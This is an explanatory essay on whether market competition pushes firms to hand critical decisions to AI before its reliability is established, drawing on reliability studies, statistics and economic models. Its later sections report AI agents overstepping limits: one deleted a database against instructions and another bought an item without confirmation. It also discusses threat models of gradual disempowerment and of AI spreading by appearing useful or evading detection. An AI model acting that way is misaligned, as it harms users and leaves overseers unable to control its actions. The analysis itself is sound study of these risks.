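# When competition pushes firms to hand critical decisions to AI before it is reliable enough

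## What it means for competition to force a decision onto AI

Competition between firms can speed up the automation of decisions. A lender that approves loans in seconds may draw customers from one that takes two days, and the slower lender may then install a similar system before anyone has shown that it judges borrowers well. AI has widened the range of decisions subject to this pressure, from loan approvals and refunds to changes in working software. Researchers disagree about how often firms hand over such decisions too early, and why. Some think competition leaves a firm no real choice, while others expect regulators, customers and the firm's own losses to limit the use of unreliable systems. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use "reliable" and "forced" to mean different things.

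### Delegation and critical decisions

Delegation means letting an AI or other automated system make a decision that takes effect without a person judging the case. For example, an insurer delegates when its software rejects a claim and sends the letter. It keeps human review if a claims handler reads the software's recommendation first and has the time, information and authority to overrule it. A handler who must clear a recommendation every ten seconds has too little time to judge each claim, so in practice the insurer has delegated those decisions too.

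A decision is critical if its errors can ruin the firm or seriously harm people or markets. Setting a drug dose, steering a truck and placing large trades all qualify, but choosing the picture for an advertisement usually does not.

Public argument about AI races mostly concerns developers, the firms that build and sell AI systems. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgments, one anonymous respondent expected market pressure to make firms release models even when they know serious harm is probable, as had happened in the car and chemical industries. Adopters, the firms that use AI systems in their business, are in a different position. A hospital or freight company usually cannot inspect the model it buys. It competes on price or service, and its own patients or customers suffer when the model errs.

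### Why a capable system can still be unfit

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average. The evaluation group METR, for instance, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models are improving quickly at abilities relevant to AI research and development, and that these abilities are getting harder to measure. But a model can complete longer and longer tasks half the time and still be unfit to approve payments, where failing half the time would be ruinous.

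*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently AI models answer questions they can get right once. It gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and across the variants. The researchers built the questions from ones that at least one leading model had already gotten wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the questions are not a fair sample of office work and the figures do not give an error rate for any business. They do show that a model can score well on a single try and still be quite inconsistent on nearly the same question.

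*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in work closer to business. The study tested 15 models as agents, meaning systems that act through software tools as well as answering questions, on simulated airline customer service and general research tasks. The researchers ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, injected technical faults and asked each agent how confident it was. Across 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. Their stated confidence came to match their average success rate more closely, but on the research tasks it became no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. In the airline test, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. These are only two benchmarks, and developers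 have since released stronger models than the newest ones tested, so the size of the gap between accuracy and reliability may have changed.

How much unreliability a firm can accept depends on how much harm an error would do. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own, because nobody checks its output before it takes effect. The US aviation regulator aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) models the user's payoff from relying on the system for a task as 1 − σ²/q, where σ² is the expected squared error on that task and q is high when stakes are low or checking is easy. The alternative has a payoff of zero, so relying on the system makes sense only where σ² is below q. The same system can meet that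 condition for the first draft of a letter but not for a legal filing.

In Gans's model, users see an average score but not the error on the task in front of them. He compares the system to a bridge whose pylons are the points where its answers are right. Suppose that spans of 2 and 8 meters alternate. The average span is 5 meters, but a walker spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Someone who can tolerate 6 meters would wrongly accept the bridge based on the published average. This result assumes that a firm's tasks are spread evenly across the bridge. A firm whose work clusters near the pylons does better than the average suggests, if it knows where they are.

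A system that errs less than the people it replaces may be reliable enough even if it errs often. *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND study of automated vehicles, compared early deployment with waiting for large safety gains. In the long run, waiting saved no lives under any of the conditions the study explored, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. However, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), drawing on work by Athey and colleagues, points out that a firm may do well to leave authority with a less accurate person if that person would seek out information the system lacks.

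### Why reliability takes long to establish

An AI system's reliability is established when enough testing or use has shown that its error rate is acceptable for the particular decision. A system may be reliable before anyone has shown that it is, but a firm choosing whether to delegate a decision to it has only the evidence to go on.

The statistical rule of three gives the minimum evidence needed to show that a failure rate is low. If the chance of failure on each trial is p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n trials without a failure. This is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A thousand faultless decisions therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Lowering that bound to one in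 a million takes three million faultless decisions, and someone has to check that they were faultless.

Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a major blood vessel injury. Depending on the series, that record was still compatible with a rate as high as 4 in 1,000 operations or 12 in 100. These figures are worst cases, not estimates. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which describes the rule's use in drug regulation, warns that the rule can make unobserved side effects look more frequent than they are.

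When errors are rare and serious, the amount of testing needed becomes very large. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles, and estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion. Reported injuries are some seventy times as frequent as deaths, so the same test for injuries would take about four million miles without one. Fleets have driven far more since 2016, but the arithmetic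 applies to any decision whose worst errors are rare.

It also rests on the generous assumptions that the trials resemble real use and are independent of each other, and that the system stays the same throughout. An adopter whose supplier replaces the model every few months has to argue that the old model's record applies to the new one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other methods besides test-driving, and that some uncertainty will remain regardless. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) went further, suggesting that nobody may be able to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many are on the road.

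If so, deployment is part of the test, and much depends on the firm's safety margin, meaning the spare time, staff, checks, capital or limits that stop an error from becoming an accident. A retailer can let an unproven system grant refunds of up to $50 and learn from its mistakes at little cost, but without the cap the same mistakes could be ruinous. Safety margins cost money every day, however, so a firm under pressure from its rivals has an obvious reason to cut them.

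### Who pays for the errors

Suppose an AI system saves a firm $2 on each decision but raises the error rate by 0.1 percentage points, or one extra error per thousand decisions, and each error does $10,000 of harm. Expected harm rises by 0.001 × $10,000 = $10 per decision. A firm that had to pay for all of that harm would lose $8 per decision by delegating, so it would leave the work with its staff. But if the firm pays for only a tenth of the harm, perhaps because most victims never trace the error to its source, it gains $1 per decision and delegates. Other people bear the remaining $9, and society loses $8 on every decision. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality.

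The firm and society have different standards for "reliable enough". If an error does $10,000 of harm, saving $2 per decision justifies at most one extra error in 5,000 decisions. For the firm, which pays a tenth of the harm, it justifies one in 500. If the staff made no errors, the AI would need 15,000 error-free trials to meet society's standard under the rule of three, and 1,500 to meet the firm's. The firm may not learn its mistake from experience either. If the AI makes an average of one extra error per 1,000 decisions, there is a 37% chance that after 1,000 decisions the firm has saved $2,000 and had no extra errors.

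This example involves no rival, and a monopolist would do the same. If the firm's share of the harm rose to 30%, delegating would cost it $3 to save $2, so without competition it would refuse. With competition, it would still delegate if refusing meant losing customers worth more than $1 per decision to cheaper or faster rivals. But customers who can see the errors may instead switch to a firm that kept its staff, in which case competition protects them.

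### Three senses of "forced"

People who say that competition forces firms to delegate may mean that a firm does better by delegating whatever its rivals do, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. The firm that pays for a tenth of the harm is in this position. "Forced" is a strong word for it, since the firm is better off delegating. If a rule made it pay for more than a fifth of the harm, it would no longer choose to delegate.

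People who say competition forces firms to hand decisions to AI may mean that firms which refuse will shrink or fail. The industry then changes by selection, meaning that some kinds of firm grow and others fail, whatever their managers intend. Selection can favor a bad practice if it saves money every month and causes an accident only once in ten years. A cautious firm may judge the risk correctly and still go out of business before its competitors have an accident. To show that selection is at work, one would have to follow the firms that refused and find that they shrank or failed because they refused.

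Alternatively, managers may merely believe that delegating to AI is profitable or that a firm that refuses will fail. A false belief changes a firm's conduct as much as a true one, and in either case executives say much the same thing in interviews and surveys, that they had no alternative. Such statements are good evidence of what managers think, but not of what would have happened to a firm that waited. If the belief is wrong, better information might be enough to slow the firm down, but it would not help a firm that really would go out of business if it waited.

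### Where the views part

One view is that competition leaves firms no choice, mainly through selection, in which firms that hold back lose out to those that don't. The opposing view is that markets and rules reject unreliable automation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI spreads slowly wherever errors are costly, and that regulation often enforces the delay. A third view, held by some economists, is that the outcome depends on market structure. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models deployment timing, with firms moving too early in some markets and too late in others. Firms may also be mostly copying one another, under little real pressure.

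Much of the disagreement is about who gains from speed. If the firm that deploys first keeps extra market share or profit, a first-mover advantage, then waiting puts a firm at a lasting disadvantage. The result can be a race to the bottom, in which all firms deploy early although all would earn more if all waited. Where latecomers catch up within weeks, firms gain little by deploying first.

The views also make different assumptions about who bears the losses from errors. Liability cannot fully deter a judgment-proof firm, one whose assets are smaller than the harm it can cause. Rivals may bear losses too. RAND raised the possibility that public anger over a crash by an immature driverless car could halt the whole industry.

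Whether an AI system's errors hurt the firm using it depends on who can see them. Customers notice a late delivery but seldom notice when a loan is wrongly refused. Firms that use the same or similar systems can also fail together (correlated failure), so a manager who compares results with competitors may see nothing unusual.

Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an AI system once the danger becomes known. That is plausible for a website feature, but a firm that has dismissed the people who used to make the decision would first have to hire and train replacements while its rivals kept operating.

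## The view that competition leaves firms no choice

Jan Kulveit and colleagues state this view most directly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control of the economy even if nobody wants that result, AI capabilities never jump suddenly, and no AI system turns against them. Firms hand over one kind of decision after another because AI makes those decisions more cheaply or quickly. A firm that keeps strict human oversight becomes uncompetitive because it still has staff costs and delays that its rivals have eliminated.

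Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that outsiders might not stop the process, because economic power influences politics and culture. Firms that grow by delegating may gain the means to resist rules against it, and the loss of human influence could then become practically irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone does not make the loss irreversible. People may keep the right to overrule a system, the option of replacing it and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why all of these would fail. Competition could still push firms to delegate too early even if people never lose control of the economy.

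### How the checks disappear

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) gives a hypothetical example of how a firm might stop checking an AI system's work. Staff examine the output carefully at first. After they find nothing to correct for months or years, the firm stops checking to save time. It then gives the system vaguer tasks, such as planning a whole marketing campaign instead of writing advertisements to a detailed description. These tasks require wider powers, so the firm gives the system access to bank accounts and authority to hire and fire. Hendrycks writes that companies that resist "will simply be outcompeted".

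The firm infers too much from a clean record. By the rule of three, a hundred campaigns without a disaster are still compatible with a disaster rate of three in a hundred. Hendrycks has a different concern. He assumes that AI systems will be "cheaper, more efficient, and more reliable than human labor", in which case the firm may be right to delegate, at least as far as ordinary errors go. He worries instead about what he calls selfish traits, meaning behavior that helps a system spread at people's expense, whether or not the system intends it. One firm might instruct its AI not to break the law, while a less scrupulous firm instructs its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second system has more options and will sometimes earn more, so other firms may copy it.

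Hendrycks expects this to happen because AI systems meet three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. Individuals must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, so an industry can also meet them if its firms differ in how much they delegate, keep their habits from year to year and grow at different rates. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, adds that an AI can spread by helping people build successors that are more intelligent but harder to interpret. A firm that adopted these successors would be buying better systems that its reviewers understand less.

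The conditions for selection do not determine which traits spread. In Hendrycks's own example of selection outside biology, Internet Explorer had the advantage of Microsoft's monopoly, but users kept running into errors and broken pages, and it gained a reputation for being unstable and insecure. They left it for browsers such as Chrome. Competition removed the unreliable product because its users could see the faults and could switch. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a reply on an economics blog, similarly argues that people will keep and recommend the AI systems that please them, and that few people want a ruthless assistant. Hendrycks answers that a system can spread by appearing useful without being so. This is most plausible where users cannot easily check the system's work.

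### When trading partners delegate too

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) extends the argument from single firms to chains of firms. Critch, an AI researcher and former algorithmic stock trader, imagines software that recommends more profitable decisions to managers. The managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that do not automate their decisions begin to fall behind, while the most automated ones respond faster and handle more deals. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another, forming what Critch calls a "production web". Eventually, waiting for a human-run bank seems a waste of time.

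A firm in this story may therefore delegate because its customers and suppliers have done so, even if its direct rivals are no faster than before. Critch also argues that the order of events hardly matters. Managers may automate their jobs first, or engineers may. The banks may lose the business or automate to keep it. Countries with strict rules loosen them or fall behind. On this view, persuading one careful firm to hold out would change little. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one of the walkers, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up.

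Critch's stories end in human extinction, and readers asked why an automated chief executive that served its board well would not tell the board that something was going wrong. He replied that the board itself would have given up the meetings where it could be told. At first the system reports regularly and the directors correct it. Then they notice that the meetings slow the company down, and they tell the system to act without them, even if it warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all boards keep their meetings, but they fail to agree to do so. This race to the bottom does not require foolish directors or an AI that disobeys them. The argument depends on how much business a company loses by holding the meetings, and Critch gives no figure for that.

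Ajeya Cotra, another researcher on AI risk, uses the term "obsolescence regime" for the end point of this process. In *Is it time for a pause?*, Cotra and Piper urge developers to stop when their next model would be "powerful enough to obsolete humans entirely". If AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people, a firm that relied on people could not compete, so it would have no choice but to delegate to AI. Until then, a firm that combines people with AI may do better than one that delegates everything.

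How far away that point is depends on models' reliability over long chains of steps as well as their skill. In a March 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that people perform simple steps, such as filling in a box on a web form, with about 99.99% accuracy, while models did many things with 80 or 90% accuracy. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, a twenty-step task succeeds 12% of the time at 90% accuracy per step (0.9²⁰) and 99.8% of the time at 99.99%. Models have become much better at long tasks since 2023, but errors still compound in any process that a firm lets run without checks.

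AI may also take over the work of checking decisions. *Could a company overpower nations?*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. If AI makes fraud subtler, faster and more frequent, auditors may need AI to detect it. The people whose job is to catch mistakes made by AI would then be under pressure to delegate to it too. A firm that wanted to keep human review might find that its reviewers could not keep up.

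### Survival without foresight

Economists made the core of this argument long before AI. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian argued that firms can end up with profitable practices even when their managers cannot foresee the results of their choices. Firms that make profits stay in business, whatever their reasons for acting as they did, and firms that make losses disappear. Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has gasoline stations. After a while, the only travelers still moving are those who happened to pick that road.

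On this view, an AI system can spread through an industry without anyone measuring its reliability. One manager may delegate decisions because of a sales pitch and another because of a staff shortage, and if their firms grow, delegation grows with them. A firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, not find the best possible practice.

Alchian argued that firms can survive through luck rather than skill. He used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its two players are level again. After ten years, roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing, with one player in each pair ahead for the whole decade by luck alone. A firm with an unsafe AI system can also stay ahead for years by luck. Competition quickly removes firms that run out of money, but an unsafe system can look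 like a good choice until it fails.

### Rivals that keep improving

In Alchian's account, a firm can survive by repeating what worked. William Barnett and Morten Hansen, in *The Red Queen in Organizational Evolution* (1996), described markets where repeating what worked is not enough. Competition hurts a firm's results, so the firm looks for improvements. If it finds one, its rivals do worse and start looking too. The title refers to the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. If a slow lender automates its approvals to match a faster one, both may end up with their old market shares and more bad loans than before.

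Barnett and Hansen tested the theory on the histories of retail banks in Illinois during the twentieth century. State law long restricted branches, so most banks competed with others nearby, and the researchers could work out which rivals each bank had faced and when. They compared each bank's recent and distant experience of competition with the rate at which banks failed. Banks that had faced more competition recently were less likely to fail. Banks whose experience lay far in the past were more likely to fail, as were banks that had needed to adapt to many different generations of rivals. Barnett and Hansen argue that banks learn from competition, but that the lessons go out of date.

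Barnett and Olav Sorenson (2002) later found that Illinois banks with more experience of competition grew faster and made it harder for other banks to grow and for new ones to open. Barnett and David McKendrick (2004) found that large makers of hard disk drives led in technology but did not become stronger competitors in the same way, apparently because their size protected them from competitive pressure.

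These studies are evidence that one firm's progress raises the standard for the others, but they are weaker evidence about safety. They counted failures, growth and new entrants, not accidents, so they cannot show whether the successful banks had improved their service or cut their safety margins. It is also hard to tell whether the banks that survived decades of competition learned from it or were strong from the start. The finding about outdated lessons suggests that competition does not reliably prepare firms for the future, because a practice that beats today's rivals may be a liability in conditions that none of them has met.

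### A worked example of selection

A simple calculation shows how selection can spread a dangerous practice. Suppose that delegating firms start with 10% of a market and careful firms with 90%. Delegating firms grow 10% faster per period, but each has a 2% chance per period of an error that destroys it. Careful firms never fail in this way. No firm changes its policy, no new firms enter, and a failed firm's customers move to the remaining firms in proportion to their size.

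The ratio of the delegating firms' market share to the careful firms' share starts at 10/90, or 1/9. If there are many delegating firms and they fail independently, about 2% of them disappear each period, so the ratio grows by a factor of 1.10 × 0.98 = 1.078 each period. After *t* periods it is 1.078ᵗ/9. Delegating firms hold half the market when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 9 / ln 1.078, or about 29 periods.

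Now suppose that the delegating firms all use the same AI system and that a single shared fault would destroy them all. The chance that the fault appears is again 2% per period. If it does not appear, no delegating firm fails and the ratio grows by the full factor of 1.10, so the delegating firms reach half the market in ln 9 / ln 1.10, or about 23 periods. The chance that the fault has not appeared by then is 0.98²³, or 63%, so there is a 37% chance that all of them have failed.

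| Period | Delegating firms' share, independent failures | Their share if no shared fault has occurred | Chance that a shared fault has destroyed them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 10 | 19% | 22% | 18% |
| 23 | 38% | 50% | 37% |
| 29 | 50% | 64% | 44% |
| 50 | 83% | 93% | 64% |

Delegation thus spreads fastest when it could bring down half the industry at once. Hendrycks notes that variety protects a population against this, as when farmers plant several kinds of seed so that one disease cannot destroy the whole crop. But a firm that chose a different system for the sake of variety would bear the full cost of a benefit shared by everyone.

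Delegating firms could still gain share with a failure rate much higher than 2%. If failures are independent, they gain share as long as 1.10 multiplied by their chance of survival is more than 1, which holds for any failure rate below 1/11, or about 9% per period. If a period is a year, each delegating firm could face ruin once in twelve years on average, and delegating firms as a group would still take over the market.

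A manager who cited the growth of the delegating firms as proof that their system was safe would be mistaken. After 23 periods without a shared fault, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 12% at 95% confidence, which is above the 9% limit. Adding firms does not lower this figure, because a hundred firms that run the same system through the same 23 periods supply only 23 independent trials.

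A careful firm could wait for the fault to occur and then take back the market, but the wait would average 50 periods. If the fault had not occurred by then, careful firms would hold only 7% of the market. In a growing market, they could lose share without selling less. In a market of constant size, their sales would fall by 44% by the time the delegating firms held half, and a firm with large fixed costs might not survive the wait.

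### Which premises the argument has shown

The delegating firms' growth advantage in the example is an assumption, and Kulveit, Hendrycks, Critch and Cotra assume one too. They give reasons to expect it, mainly that AI is fast and cheap, but do not measure how much faster firms grow when they delegate critical decisions. By contrast, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute found that most of about fifty kinds of consequential predictions about people, such as insurance risk, still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

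The advantage also has to come from dropping human review, not just from using AI. Suppose a firm that uses the same system but keeps its reviewers gets nine of the ten points of extra growth, and its reviewers catch the ruinous errors. Removing the reviewers then adds only about 1% to growth per period. Since 1.01 × 0.98 is about 0.99, the delegating firms would slowly lose share to the firms with reviewers. The argument is strongest where review is the bottleneck, as when a deal is gone before a person can read the terms.

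None of the four gives a failure rate for delegated decisions to weigh against the gain. Hendrycks presents evidence that competition has eroded safety, but it concerns the design of AI. People could inspect the explicit rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, whereas later systems learned for themselves and became more capable but harder to understand. This shows developers giving up one safety property for performance, but it does not show how often adopters' decisions go wrong or whether firms that kept people in charge did worse.

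Losses also have to fall on someone other than the firm. The example counts only errors that destroy the firm, so harm to customers or bystanders does not slow its growth. If damages for that harm reduced the delegating firms' growth advantage from ten points to two, their own failures would cancel the rest (1.02 × 0.98 is just under 1) and delegation would stop spreading. Critch gives a legal reason to think this would not happen. In his story, courts find it hard to hold the automated companies liable because the companies supply plentiful cheap goods and antitrust policy judges companies by consumer welfare. But low prices are no defense when a patient sues over a wrong dose, so his reason applies much better to the market power of automated firms than to the injuries they cause.

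Contracts could also make the responsible party bear the losses. Marginal Revolution suggests that people could control AI systems as they control employees, with contracts that reward good results. For a firm adopting AI, a contract that makes the developer pay for the system's errors is more practical. Either kind works only if someone can recognize a bad result and trace it to the decision that caused it, and if whoever owes the money has enough to pay.

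## The view that markets reject unreliable automation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a firm usually bears enough of the losses from its AI system's errors to be careful with it. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread much as electricity and the internet did, with great effects that take decades to arrive. They expect people to stay in control of AI mainly because of market forces, since "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense", and they want regulation to fill the gaps.

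### Why errors slow adoption

A developer can release a better model overnight, but customers need much longer to make use of it. Someone has to build a product around the model, employees have to learn when to trust it, and the firm may have to reorganize its work. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced steam power with electricity but changed nothing else saved little. The large gains took about forty years, because owners first had to redesign whole factories around the production line and change how they hired and trained workers.

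Learning from experience is also slow where errors can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, needed only hours because losing a game harmed no one. Driverless cars improved through a similar cycle of trial and correction, but safety limited how much larger each round could be than the last, and the process took over two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to proceed in the same way, trusting a system with important tasks only after it does well at minor ones. A system without common sense would then fail while it could still do little harm. In their example, if a robot told to get paper clips from a store as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before giving it anything important to do.

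Such trials catch common faults much better than rare ones. Hendrycks describes the same progression from minor tasks to wider powers, but presents it as the way checks disappear.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a person to approve each decision. They write that this usually gives up much of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer approves decisions without scrutiny or the firm loses to a less safe competitor. On this point they agree with Kulveit and Hendrycks. They expect firms to use cheaper controls, such as auditing systems before use, monitoring them for unusual behavior, restricting their access to data and tools, and installing automatic cutoffs. They accept that firms will always be tempted to let AI do whole jobs, but think the resulting errors will discourage it. Audits, monitoring and cutoffs are safety margins, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether firms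 under competitive pressure would keep paying for them, and the essay has no data on that.

### Where they expect races to the bottom

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, citing American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and early aviation. In these industries, companies could leave the costs of poor safety to workers or customers who had no good way to judge the danger. They say the races ended once regulation made the companies bear those costs. They think some uses of AI will need similar rules, but that safety already pays in others, such as driverless cars, where the cautious Waymo outlasted Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit.

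Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a market that failed is social media. TikTok pushed its competitors to fill their feeds with more algorithmic recommendations, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the companies probably paid too little attention to safety. After a road crash, investigators can usually tell whether the vehicle was at fault, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. It is much harder to show that a recommendation algorithm harmed a particular person, and researchers still disagree about the overall effects. Regulators were also slow to act.

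They predict that some uses of AI will resemble transport and others social media, but do not estimate how many. Many business decisions look more like social media in this respect. An applicant wrongly refused a loan sees only one decision, and cannot tell whether the lender's system makes mistakes more often than its competitors' systems do.

A firm's losses may also come too late to protect anyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and could destroy vast amounts of data before its owner went out of business. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they add that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker can do harm without fitting AI into an organization. A new firm with few staff and few assets is partly similar, because it has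 no old procedures to rebuild and, if it could not pay court-ordered damages, has little to lose from a serious error.

### Whether adoption has been slow

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where no regulation stood in the way. Their evidence mostly concerned systems that an institution has to approve and install, such as insurance and criminal-risk prediction, which still relied on old statistical methods. Two of their examples fit the claim less well. A tool from the software company Epic for warning doctors of sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Automated trading may have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, and new curbs on trading came only afterwards. Neither example shows how quickly firms adopted the systems, but both systems were in use before anyone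 had found their faults.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replied that the essay had looked at the most cautious adopters, while the boldest ones determine how quickly AI is adopted. A doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone, even if the hospital holds long meetings before it buys a prediction tool. The project's forecasters, who expect very fast AI progress, cited studies in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year.

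Narayanan and Kapoor answered in a September 2025 guide, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that such figures show how many people use AI but not what they use it for. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but the uses counted included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. A doctor who does this still makes the decision and remains liable for malpractice.

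Neither the 76% figure nor the 12% figure measures delegation. Some users have delegated without meaning to, such as the lawyers who filed documents citing cases that a chatbot had invented. Neither side knows how often professionals accept an AI system's answer without reading it, which is the figure needed to settle the dispute. The argument about bold adopters is also incomplete, because a lawyer who stops checking citations puts pressure on others only if doing so wins clients.

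The 2025 claim looks weakest for software. Rabanser and colleagues, who include Narayanan and Kapoor, wrote in 2026 that agents were "rapidly transitioning from research prototypes to deployed systems" that modify code and manage databases on their own. They describe an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a working database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. Losing a database can ruin a small firm, so some of these decisions are critical. Rabanser and colleagues also point out that coding assistants could spread widely while still unreliable because programmers reviewed the output. A firm can therefore learn little from that record about what will happen if it drops the review.

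In a July 2026 keynote, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that the reliability his team measured had risen only five or ten percentage points in about two years. He said that, for now, an agent can be any two of general-purpose, used for high-stakes tasks and automated, but not all three. He added that many companies that had hastily automated business processes with agents were recognizing the limits, the costs and even legal liabilities.

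If he is right about those companies, they are correcting their mistakes in response to losses, as his theory predicts. But they also rushed, which they would have less reason to do if his theory were right. For a critical decision, correction may also come too late, because the failure that prompts it may ruin the firm or injure a customer.

In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with some of their critics about the near future. Both sides expected that, until AI could do virtually everything that top humans can, industries would hand over tasks slowly, as those industries became convinced that it was reliable enough. They also agreed that AI might still be unfit in 2029 for settings that demand very high assurance, and that nobody should give current AI autonomous control of critical systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted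 that their view would be wrong if AI as able as top humans were in use within the decade.

### When a reputation is worth protecting

Whether the threat of losing customers keeps a firm reliable depends on how much the firm would lose. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) studied a market where no court enforces promises and buyers learn a product's quality only after paying. They assumed that a cheated buyer tells all other buyers, and that none of them ever buys from the firm again. Even so, every firm cheats if competition has pushed the price of good products down to their cost. An honest firm earns no profit at that price, so it loses nothing when its customers leave, and until they do it can profit by selling poor products at the price of good ones. Buyers who foresee this will pay only for the lowest quality, so no firm supplies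 anything better.

A firm has a reason to stay honest if its price is far enough above cost, because it would lose that premium on future sales if it cheated buyers. Carl Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) explains why new firms do not compete the premium away. A newcomer has to sell good products at the price of poor ones until buyers learn to trust it, and the later premium only repays this early loss.

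A simplified version of the argument needs four quantities. Let *g* be the one-off gain from cutting corners, *m* the yearly premium that a good name earns, *r* the yearly discount rate and *q* the chance that buyers notice. A premium of *m* every year from next year onward is worth *m/r* today, so the firm stays reliable if

*g* < *q* · *m/r*.

Suppose that *g* is $2 million, *m* is $0.5 million and *r* is 10%. The good name is worth 0.5/0.1 = $5 million. If buyers are certain to notice, the firm would lose $5 million to gain $2 million, so it stays reliable. If there is a 30% chance that buyers notice, the expected loss is $1.5 million and the firm cuts corners. The expected loss equals the gain when the chance is 40%, so the firm stays reliable only if the chance is higher than that.

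Delegation usually saves money every year. The same condition applies if *g* is the yearly saving and *q* is the chance that buyers notice in any given year, because the firm faces the same choice each year. A delay in losing the premium also weakens the deterrent. If buyers were certain to notice a single lapse but the firm kept its premium for ten extra years, the loss would be worth $5 million/1.1¹⁰, or $1.93 million, today, and the firm would cut corners.

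Rachel Kranton showed in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality* (2003) that firms competing for customers may cut prices until the premium is too small to keep quality high. If *g* and *r* are unchanged, a smaller premium deters the firm from lowering quality only if buyers are more likely to notice.

| Yearly premium | Value of the good name | Chance of notice above which the firm stays reliable |
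|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $5 million | 40% |
| $0.3 million | $3 million | 67% |
| $0.25 million | $2.5 million | 80% |
| $0.1 million | $1 million | None: it cuts corners even if buyers always notice |

Competition can also make the threat of losing customers more serious. In *Reputation and Competition* (2002), Johannes Hörner modeled buyers who see only results, which depend partly on effort and partly on luck. Disappointed buyers leave because they can go to another firm with a good record, and good firms work hard to avoid losing them. A good firm that has bad luck loses its customers too. A monopolist's customers may notice its errors but have nowhere else to go.

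More rivals can therefore make a firm either more or less careful. Price competition among lenders whose mistakes nobody sees would reduce *m* and leave *q* low. Competition among delivery companies with public records of late parcels might do the opposite.

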